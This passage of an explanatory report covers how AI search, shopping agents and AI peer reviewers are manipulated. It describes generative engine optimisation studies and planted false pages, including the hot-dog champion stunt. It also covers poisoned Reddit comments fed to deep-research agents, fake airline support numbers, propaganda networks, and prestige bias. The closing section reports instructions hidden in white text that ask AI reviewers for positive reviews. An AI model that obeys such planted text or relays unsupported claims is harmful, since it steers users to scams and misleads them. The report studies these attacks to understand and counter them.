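| 3 | 20 | Test institute | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 30 | Manufacturer | 0.37 | 11.0 |

The manufacturer has 60 of the 100 words, but only 29.2 of the 54.2 weighted words, or 54 per cent. If the first two sentences changed places, its share would rise to 61 per cent.

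The measure ignores what a sentence means, so "Owners dispute the manufacturer's figure of nine years" would raise the manufacturer's score if it cited the manufacturer's page. A higher score also doesn't mean a better answer, and *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures the answer's usefulness separately.

### What the edits gained

The study compared nine edits with the unedited page.

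| Edit | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

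The famous 40 per cent is the relative gain from the best edit. With five pages competing, adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer by about eight percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues don't consider the gain from an authoritative tone significant. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim.

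Some of these edits also change what a page claims. In one example, about robots in the workforce, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5 per cent. The model that wrote the answer may simply have had more to quote, whether or not the figure was true.

### C-SEO Bench and the power of coming first

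*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six datasets contain requests for recommendations of retail products, video games or books, and the other three contain questions about general topics, news or debated issues. The study measured how many places earlier an answer cited a document after it was edited.

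Only three of 54 combinations of edit and dataset brought a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, all in product recommendations, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the best edits in 2023, lowered a document's rank by an average of 0.53 places on general questions and 0.80 on debates. The most successful edit was putting a summary at the top of the document. For retail products, it improved the document's rank in 26.2 per cent of cases and worsened it in 12.8 per cent.

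Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, and the 2023 figures partly support them. Adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer's words by 43 per cent and its position-weighted share by 41 per cent. The answers therefore gave the page more words without moving them towards the beginning. An edit can do that without changing which page the answer cites first. The two studies also used different models, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

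Puerto and colleagues then moved a document, with its text unchanged, to the top of the list that the model received. The table shows how many places documents gained with GPT-4o mini from this move and from the best edit for each dataset.

| Dataset | Best edit | Document placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Shop goods | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| General questions | 0.10 | 0.87 |
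| News | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 |

These effects are large because several of the documents could answer the question, whereas Li and colleagues' tests of position had only one right answer. But an experimenter can put a document first with a line of code, while a website has to compete for that place in the search results, so the table doesn't show which kind of effort is more worthwhile.

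### Why the gain can vanish when everyone adopts the edit

Suppose ten sellers offer equally good bicycles, and an edit is so effective that a model ranks every edited listing above every unedited one. Before anyone edits, a seller's average rank is 5.5. If k sellers edit, they share the top k places, and each gains on average:

gain = 5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2 places

If only one seller edits, that seller gains 4.5 places on average. If five edit, each gains 2.5, and if all ten edit, none gains. Yet each seller always has a reason to edit. If k others have edited, an unedited listing has an average rank of (k + 11)/2 and an edited one (k + 2)/2, so editing gains 4.5 places whatever k is. All ten sellers therefore pay for the edit and end up with the same average rank as before.

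Real edits are far weaker, but Puerto and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied an edit to between one and ten documents. For the two best edits, the gain per edited document shrank steadily as more documents were edited, and approached zero when all ten were.

Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once. When every page cited sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 per cent in visibility and the page ranked first lost 30 per cent. They see this as a chance for small websites to compete with large ones. The fifth page probably started with much less visibility, so the two changes may be closer in size than the percentages make them look. If the fifth page started with 8 per cent of the answer and the first with 35 per cent, the fifth would gain about 9 points and the first would lose about 11.

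An edit that leaves every seller's rank unchanged could still help buyers if it adds facts that the listings lacked, but it would hurt them if it filled all ten listings with the same padding.

### Product descriptions written for AI shoppers

The effect of an edit is easier to see in a shop, because the agent has to pick something. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents chose one of eight products. The agents shopped 200 times for each type of product, and the products appeared in a new order each time. A second model then looked at the sales figures and rewrote one product's description, under instructions not to invent features, and the agents shopped another 200 times.

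The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of the cases the rewrite had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Each product got only one rewrite. A seller could test dozens on the same model and publish the most effective one, so the averages probably understate what a seller can achieve.

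The shop's placement and labelling of products also had large effects. Claude bought a product about five times as often from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10 per cent chance of selection to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

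Rewriting a page based on a guess about what raises its rank often lowers it instead. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) took shopping requests from a Reddit forum, matched each with ten Amazon listings and rewrote one of the ten. They tried 15 rewriting styles on five models. When GPT-5 ranked the listings, an authoritative tone lowered a listing by 1.40 places and an advertising style lowered it by 2.02. The ranking prompt appears to have included an instruction to mark down manipulative descriptions, which may explain part of these drops.

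The researchers next had a model repeatedly revise the 15 rewriting instructions in response to the rankings. The instructions became more alike, and most ended up asking for factual, well-organised text with keywords and phrases that a buyer might use. The resulting gains in rank were modest, usually less than half a place with GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

Bagga and colleagues also tested rewrites that were meant to manipulate. Extreme superlatives cost a listing 4.14 places with GPT-5, and the model flagged every such listing as questionable. The researchers then optimised the instruction behind these rewrites to rank well without being flagged. The instruction shifted towards a neutral, careful tone, and its rewrites gained 0.52 places and were flagged in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. They conclude that, under this simple defence, better content improves a listing's rank and manipulation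 doesn't. The result about tone is convincing, but a low flag rate can't show that the claims are true, since a false claim made in a calm tone would also escape the flag. Volunteers gave rewrites from one honest instruction an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listings, but they didn't check the rewrites optimised to avoid flags.

### What happens in deployed AI search

In these experiments the model had already received the page. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, also studied how pages reach the model. Every day for 90 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions, mostly about home internet in the United States, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

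Marketers often advise companies to add a block of frequently asked questions, but Chen and Koudas found that pages with such a block had no citation advantage over other pages from the same website. Across all websites, pages with a block had 18.1 per cent more citations than pages without one. However, the most-cited websites use these blocks more often, and AI systems cite those sites for other reasons too. Summary boxes, named authors and special markup also lost their apparent benefit when pages were compared only within the same website.

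Pages that closely matched users' questions were still cited more. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better than the best paragraph of another page on the same site had 15.5 per cent more citations. This agrees with the edits to ConflictingQA, in which making a page more relevant helped but changing its style did not.

Even so, all the page properties together explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website. Whether ChatGPT's search retrieved a page explained 32 per cent. ChatGPT cited only pages its search found, and it wrote new search queries for every answer. It also named many brands from memory, since 46 per cent of its brand mentions had no supporting page. Citation patterns also changed quickly, so an edit that seems to work in June may stop working by September. The study used small models through the companies'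 APIs, including GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, so app users may see different sources.

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, about products with the same specifications: an original and five rewrites by different methods. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six links and asked for a ranking. Pages rewritten with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, came first for 66 to 76 per cent of the brands, against 17 per cent expected by chance. Pages with added statistics came first for 5 to 11 per cent.

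This is the strongest evidence that wording alone can win, but it has several weaknesses. CORE's last revisions used ChatGPT's own rankings of these products, and three of the researchers had helped to develop the method. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same texts directly, usually put CORE's version last and most often chose the original. Gemini's results were also unstable, in a way that a preference for one end of the list can't explain. With equal prices, CORE won 82.5 per cent of the time when the links were in random order, but 29 per cent when its link always came first and 24 per cent when it always came last.

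The researchers also supplied the links, so the pages didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) has the same limitation. The researchers told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, and it cited 48 per cent of the repaired versions and 39 per cent of the originals. The 2026 survey gives a low rating to the evidence that any honest edit durably makes a page easier to find across several AI search engines.

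### Three edits to one page

Suppose the Velmora page originally says: "Our advanced battery keeps you riding for years." The company has tested 12 batteries in a laboratory at 20 °C, and they lasted for the equivalent of nine years of weekly charging. It could make any of these edits:

| Kind of edit | New text |
|---|---|
| Clearer writing | How long does the battery last? In our laboratory test of 12 batteries, about nine years of weekly charging at 20 °C. Cold weather shortens this. |
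| Marketing | Forget about battery worries. The Velmora is built to keep you riding for up to nine years. |
| Deception | Independent engineers tested 2,400 batteries and measured an average life of 9.1 years. |

The first edit answers the buyer's question and gives the conditions under which the answer holds. The second uses the same test but leaves out the conditions, and "up to" protects the company if a battery fails after five years. The third cites an invented test. A buyer who could read the company's test records would find good support for the first claim, weak support for the second and none for the third.

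Tone is a poor guide to trustworthiness here, because the third edit, which is false, sounds more sober than the marketing language in the second. A model that penalises advertising language would rate the second edit lower and might rate the third higher.

A company can also slip from the first kind of edit to the third. If it asks a model to add statistics but supplies none, the model may make them up. Kong and colleagues' instruction for adding statistics allowed hypothetical data. A program that compared each description with the product's specifications flagged all 80 resulting descriptions, including one that claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention" that nobody had measured. The program flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, so a page could win without invented numbers.

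### What Google and Microsoft allow

In May, Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI answers. In the guide, Google says website owners needn't rewrite content just for AI systems, break it into small pieces or add special files for language models, and discourages them from seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites. Google has an interest in discouraging such tactics, but Chen and Koudas's comparisons within websites support its advice on markup.

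Google also extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the change to 15 May 2026 and reports that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. A site that violates Google's spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google detects violations through automated systems and, where necessary, human review.

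Microsoft is more welcoming of generative engine optimisation. Its *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* treats the practice as normal and offers website owners data on when AI answers cite their sites. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft's rewritten Bing guidelines recommend stating facts directly, keeping each page to one topic and putting essential information near the top. The guidelines also count language engineered to trigger citations as abuse.

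Both companies' rules depend partly on the author's purpose, so even accurate pages can break them. A site with a hundred accurate pages, one for each way of asking about battery life, breaks Google's rules if its owner made them mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers. The invented test of 2,400 batteries is more clearly wrong, and Google's definition of spam includes deceiving users, but it is harder to detect. Hidden text leaves traces in a page's code and mass-produced pages resemble each other, whereas a single false sentence looks like any other. Kong and colleagues could catch invented numbers because they had the specifications of every product. A shop could do the same if it required sellers to submit their test records with their descriptions.

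## False pages and comments planted on the open web

A shop can ask its sellers for test records, but anyone can publish a false claim on the open web and wait for an AI system to find it. When the claim reaches a user, retrieval, source judgement or both have failed. Retrieval fails when the search returns a false page and misses better ones, and source judgement fails when the model relies on a page more than it should. For example, retrieval is at fault if a search about the Velmora returns a scam site and misses the manufacturer's, while source judgement is at fault if the search returns both and the model relies on the scam site. Outsiders usually see only the final answer and its citations, so they often have to infer which step failed.

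### A hot-dog champion invented in 20 minutes

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. It ranked Germain first and cited the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), some of the other contestants were imaginary and others were real journalists who had given permission.

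The article took about 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) were repeating its claims as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The trick still worked on AI Overviews on 24 February, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

Germain's topic was an easy target because, like bixonimania, it was a data void, with hardly any competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for it.

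Retrieval probably worked as intended here, since Germain's page was the best match for the question. The error was in judging the source, because the systems accepted Germain's title when the only evidence for it was Germain's own website. Even without detecting that the championship was fictional, they could have written that Germain's website ranks Germain first, which was true. Claude's resistance is weak evidence of better judgement, because Claude may never have found the page.

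News coverage soon added other sources on the topic. On 25 February, an anonymous reader commented on Schneier's security blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), pasting in an answer from the chatbot Grok. The answer described the planted article as deliberately fake and explained the experiment. As with bixonimania, Grok may only have been repeating the news coverage. Google's extended spam policy helps only if Google recognises such a page as spam.

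### One comment on a page that keeps coming back

An attacker can add a false comment to a page that a model's search already finds, instead of publishing a new page that the search might miss. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how well this works on deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations.

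The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract, to three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that the systems retrieved came from platforms with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. The same pages often came back for different questions. The researchers measured this as a page's recurrence:

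ρ(u) = questions for which the system retrieved page u / all questions on the topic

One YouTube video appeared for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Someone who comments on a page like that can reach many users without knowing how they will word their questions.

Zhang and colleagues posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product. It added them to the excerpt from the page that had recurred most for that topic. These excerpts normally had about 25 words, so the addition was prominent. The chance that a report mentions the invented name is then:

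P(mention) = P(agent receives the text) × P(mention, if it receives the text)

| System | Received the planted text | Mentioned the name, if received | Mentioned the name, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of reports that cite the planted text as 38 to 51 per cent. That range comes from the third column, which excludes reports whose agent never received the text. Across all reports, the success rate was 22 to 37 per cent, which is still high for one sentence on one page. In one example, Co-STORM called an invented restaurant in Austin "highly recommended" and cited a Reddit thread.

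Results varied widely by topic. STORM mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service every time it received the text, but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to discount text about unknown cryptocurrencies, though the numbers for each topic are small. For weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-generated pages recurred, so the planted text never reached the agents.

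Agents that read whole pages were also vulnerable. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. This text made up at most 4 per cent of everything an agent retrieved, but between 18 and 31 per cent of all reports mentioned the invented name.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a forum about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, using planted text to promote a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, 10 per cent of the total.

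All the systems in the main experiment wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current products. The simulation also assumes that the comment survives moderation and that the search engine picks it up. The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without planting false content on the real web, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's product therefore looks less exposed, unless it reads such pages without citing them.

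In this experiment, the searches kept leading to a few pages that anyone could edit, and the model then treated a stranger's unsupported recommendation as a finding.

Blocking all platforms that host user-generated content stops the attack. Zhang and colleagues say this also makes reports worse, but the quality score they used fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score misses the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for a question such as where to eat in Austin. A filter for unnatural language would remove ordinary posts before planted ones, because the planted text was more fluent.

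A model could also screen each excerpt from these platforms before the agent uses it. That would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, which seems acceptable for a long report. The researchers calculated this increase but did not test how many planted comments the screen would catch.

### Support numbers on borrowed domains

Borrowed reputation is the credibility that a false claim, such as one in a Reddit comment, gains from appearing on a domain that people or search engines have reason to trust. Song and colleagues found that a web address alone can change which result a model picks. But an address identifies only the site, and many sites carry text that their owners didn't write.

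The security company Aurascape describes a campaign in which criminals put fake airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites. AI assistants then presented the numbers as official. Giving a model the page's web address normally helps it spot an impostor, but here it would make the deception more convincing because the address belongs to a real institution.

In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a wider campaign they called Dark Sourcery. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which relies on the trade publication Israel Defense, reports that their software had detected attacks involving 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. The attackers published large numbers of posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes gave the attackers' phone numbers or links as the companies'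 own. A traveller who called to change a flight would reach a fake call centre, which asked for card details or charged far more than the airline.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that the attackers targeted, not the answers that contained a false number, so it can't be compared with the success rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a rate for a related risk. The security company asked four AI systems about the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7 per cent of the 2,905 answers it collected.

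Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that the problem fell outside its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed their report because the varying answers made the results hard to reproduce, according to NEWSru.co.il. Reproducibility is a sensible requirement for ordinary software bugs but a poor one here. If 5 per cent of answers about an airline contain a false number, someone who asks ten times has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), yet about 5,000 of every 100,000 people who ask will receive it.

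The airline publishes the right support number on its own website, so a search that misses that page has failed. If the search returns the page and the model still takes the number from a PDF on a university's website, the model has judged its sources badly. A system could refuse to give any support number that it hadn't found on the company's own domain, and link to the contact page instead. This rule would not help with restaurant recommendations, where no single source is authoritative.

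### Fake shops in shopping answers

The same rule would be harder to apply in shopping, because many legitimate shops don't belong to the brands they sell. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which drew on The Verge's report of the test.

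Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi counted any mention of a risky site, even with a warning. It also counted suspected counterfeit sellers, and abandoned domains that a fraudster could take over later. These rates therefore don't measure how many shoppers were sent to a scam. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent mentioned it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it. About 9 per cent of all 6,795 answers contained a risky site, so roughly 5 per cent recommended one. Podqi sells protection against this problem and has an interest in a large number, but even 5 per cent is too high when a mistake can give someone's card details to a fraudster.

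ChatGPT warned users in 24 per cent of its answers that included risky sites. If each system gave the same number of answers, Gemini and Perplexity together warned users in only about 3 per cent of theirs. Gemini's low overall rate therefore seems to come from showing fewer risky sites, while ChatGPT showed more of them but recognised them more often.

Sixteen per cent of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites included risky sites. Some brands have no regional shop, and when asked about one, the systems sometimes invented a site. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were genuine. Risky sites appeared about half as often in answers about well-known brands as in answers about smaller ones, which probably have fewer accurate pages to compete with the false ones.

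The overall rate fell from 12 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the second, later the same month. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their accuracy and protection against fraudulent sites. Perplexity cited its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. Antipov notes that Podqi wrote the questions itself, so the test can't measure how many real shoppers clicked on a bad link or lost money.

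A data void can open when a company closes. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, left it without an official website. Futurism reports that when customers kept searching for the name, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT sending them to clones of the old shop. ChatGPT should have said that the shop no longer existed. TechSpot adds that ChatGPT also linked to a clone of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer. Dunelm still trades, so a data void can't explain that error. Either the search missed the real shop or the model failed to tell it from the copy.

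The marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company in simulated search results, so the test did not depend on whether a real search would find it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that models recommended the company in up to 100 per cent of runs. Although a model can't determine from a handful of results that a company is fictional, it can report how little evidence it has.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

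Political propaganda raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, which is separate from the Soviet newspaper in the Yale experiment, consists of about 150 websites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The AI Incident Database cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for machines. They call this tactic LLM grooming, or publishing text in bulk so that it enters a language model's training data or search results.

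In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. They had tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts. The researchers work at universities in Britain and Switzerland, though some accounts credit the audit to Harvard, whose journal published it.

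The choice of questions explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports that six of the ten chatbots confirmed the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" This prompt produced no references to the Pravda network, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to their audit.

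An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false story in 60 per cent of answers to leading questions and 5 per cent of answers to neutral ones. If a share ℓ of the questions in an audit are leading, the audit will report:

repetition rate = 5 + 55ℓ per cent

An audit of the same chatbot would report 5 per cent if all the questions were neutral and about 33 per cent if half were leading.

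Wording is unlikely to be the only cause. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had spread them, so its audit can show that planted stories get through, but not how often ordinary users encounter them. The audits also covered different chatbots at different times. By the autumn of 2025, fact-checks and coverage of NewsGuard's own report had given chatbots better pages to find. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), describes trying two of NewsGuard's stories on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both dismissed the stories and linked to fact-checkers. Separating these causes would require asking the same chatbots leading and neutral versions of the same questions on the same day, about both widely covered and obscure stories.

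Alyukov and colleagues found "little evidence" of grooming and argue that chatbots cite these websites when they find little else on a topic. This explanation fits the other cases, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Lawfare describes how repeating specific terms across fringe websites can exploit a data void, a topic with few other sources. Anyone who invents a scandal and gives it a distinctive name creates such a void, because no honest page covers it yet. An audit of chatbots' answers can't show whether the publisher planned this.

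The remedy depends on how the false stories reach chatbots. If the stories had entered the training data, developers would have to clean it. If chatbots find them through search, one good fact-check may be enough, provided the search retrieves it. Until someone publishes a fact-check, the answer depends on how well the chatbot judges its sources, and the chatbot should report that it found the claim only on websites that spread propaganda.

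A more recent test supports the more optimistic view. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", although the AI summaries in some search engines warranted more caution. NewsGuard's involvement makes it less likely that the questions were easier than in 2025.

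International stories attract fact-checkers, while a race for a state legislature may have only one or two reporters covering it. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) described a network of fake local news sites in 14 American states. Researchers believe its operators wanted chatbots to favour certain candidates. Finding out whether they succeeded would require asking chatbots the questions that local voters ask.

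## Academic papers written to win over AI reviewers

Before publishing a paper, scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge it, a process called peer review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI in peer review, often against the rules. An author can try to persuade a reviewer's language model with a famous name or a confident tone, or hide an instruction in the paper and hope the model follows it.

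### The same paper under a famous name

Many journals tell reviewers who wrote a paper. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this information affects AI reviewers by giving four models 330 economics papers. Each paper appeared once without an author, once under each of 20 names (ten of leading economists and ten invented) and once under each of six universities, which makes 8,910 evaluations per model. The models rated each version from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (acceptance without changes).

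GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the names of leading male economists than when they carried no name. That difference is larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Three of the four models favoured famous names, and all four favoured MIT and Harvard. Invented names made no measurable difference, so the models were responding to reputation rather than just the presence of a name.

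People may respond to an author's reputation even more strongly than models do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that invited 3,300 reviewers to judge a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When only the little-known author's name appeared, 65.4 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48.2 per cent when no name appeared and 22.6 per cent when the laureate's did. The experiment used a single unpublished paper, so its effect isn't directly comparable with the models' ratings of published ones.

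Newer models still respond to an author's reputation. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that rates papers from 0 to 10. The prompt described the author either as a less established researcher or as a well-known one with over 100,000 citations. Describing the author as well known raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four models, including Claude Opus 5, but not in GPT-5.6 Sol.

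The average gap between the two descriptions fell only from 0.39 points with the abstract alone to 0.32 with the full main text, even though an author's reputation should matter less once the model has more direct evidence. The gap's exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same combination of text and prompt.

Naming an unknown institution may lower a paper's review score more than naming a famous one raises it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 ICLR papers, adding one sentence to the models' instructions about where each paper came from. Attributing a paper to a "world-leading lab" raised its score by an average of 0.25 points out of 10, while attributing it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72. The sentence was in the instructions, not in the paper,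 so the models may have treated it as something they were supposed to consider.

### When half a point matters

A shift of this size changes the outcome only for papers near the borderline. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on ten articles that a leading journal had already published, so few were likely to be rejected. Attributing the articles to a less prestigious university raised the share of reviews recommending rejection only from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent.

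In *Justice in Judgment*, Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had language models review 252 ICLR papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. The model QwQ-32B favoured accepting 21.4 per cent of the rejected papers when the author came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5 per cent when the university ranked lower. It favoured rejecting 3.2 per cent of the accepted papers when the university ranked highly, and 7.9 per cent when it ranked lower. Some models gave reasons in their reviews, such as "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

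A model's final rating can also conceal a preference. Vasu and colleagues therefore calculated an expected rating from the probability P(r) that the model gave each possible rating r:

expected rating = Σ r · P(r)

Suppose a model gives a paper from a famous university a 70 per cent chance of a rating of 6 and a 30 per cent chance of a 7. For a lesser-known university, the chances are 80 and 20 per cent. The most likely rating is 6 in both cases, but the expected rating falls from 6.3 to 6.2.

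For accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B gave the same final rating in 94.2 per cent of comparisons between the two groups of universities, so an editor who saw only the final ratings would rarely see any effect. Its expected rating was higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6 per cent of comparisons and lower in 26.6 per cent. Differences as small as 0.01 points count, so these percentages show the direction of the preference but not its size.

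Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models on 165 ICLR papers and found no preference for prestigious affiliations. The average score from Qwen2.5-VL was 7.43 without an affiliation, 7.44 with a prestigious one and 7.38 with an obscure one. But the two models hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Without figures or author names, both gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Because the models gave almost every paper about a 7, they had little room to reward a famous university. They also found only 12.1 per cent of the errors that Alharbi had planted in the papers, or 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check the claims.

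### Removing the name

Howell and colleagues recommend deleting the author's name and institution before giving a paper to a model, rather than telling the model to be fair, because an editor can check exactly what text the model receives.

A model may still recognise a paper's author after the names are removed. When asked, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten anonymised papers in Howell and colleagues' study. Earlier versions and press coverage had probably entered its training data, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent recognition. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest models can identify a text's author from the writing, though they do worse with less-known authors. Anonymity may therefore fail most often for famous researchers, who gain most from being recognised. Neither study tested whether models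 use this knowledge when they review papers.

### Cautious claims and confident replies

A paper's tone can also change its score. Wang, Liu and colleagues had each paper's main claims rewritten in cautious, neutral and bold styles. The cautious version lost an average of 0.39 points, and they conclude that AI reviewers give lower scores for caution but not higher scores for confidence.

The results for each model only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 deducted 0.52 points for caution and 0.10 for boldness, but GPT 5.1 deducted about the same for each, 0.26 and 0.24. A cautious rewrite can also weaken a paper's claims, as edits for objectivity did to web pages in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

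Confidence worked better after the review. When a reply firmly rejected the model's criticisms but offered no new evidence, the score rose by 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT, and no paper's score fell. Authors can normally reply to reviewers, so this weakness is easy to exploit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that when rewording raises a paper's score, the new version may simply explain the same science more clearly. Hidden instructions can't be defended this way because they don't make the paper any clearer.

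### The white text of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, most of them about computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. According to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), the instructions were one to three sentences long and asked for praise or told the model to leave out weaknesses. White text or extremely small type hid them from human readers. In one paper The Guardian saw, the white text came directly below the abstract.

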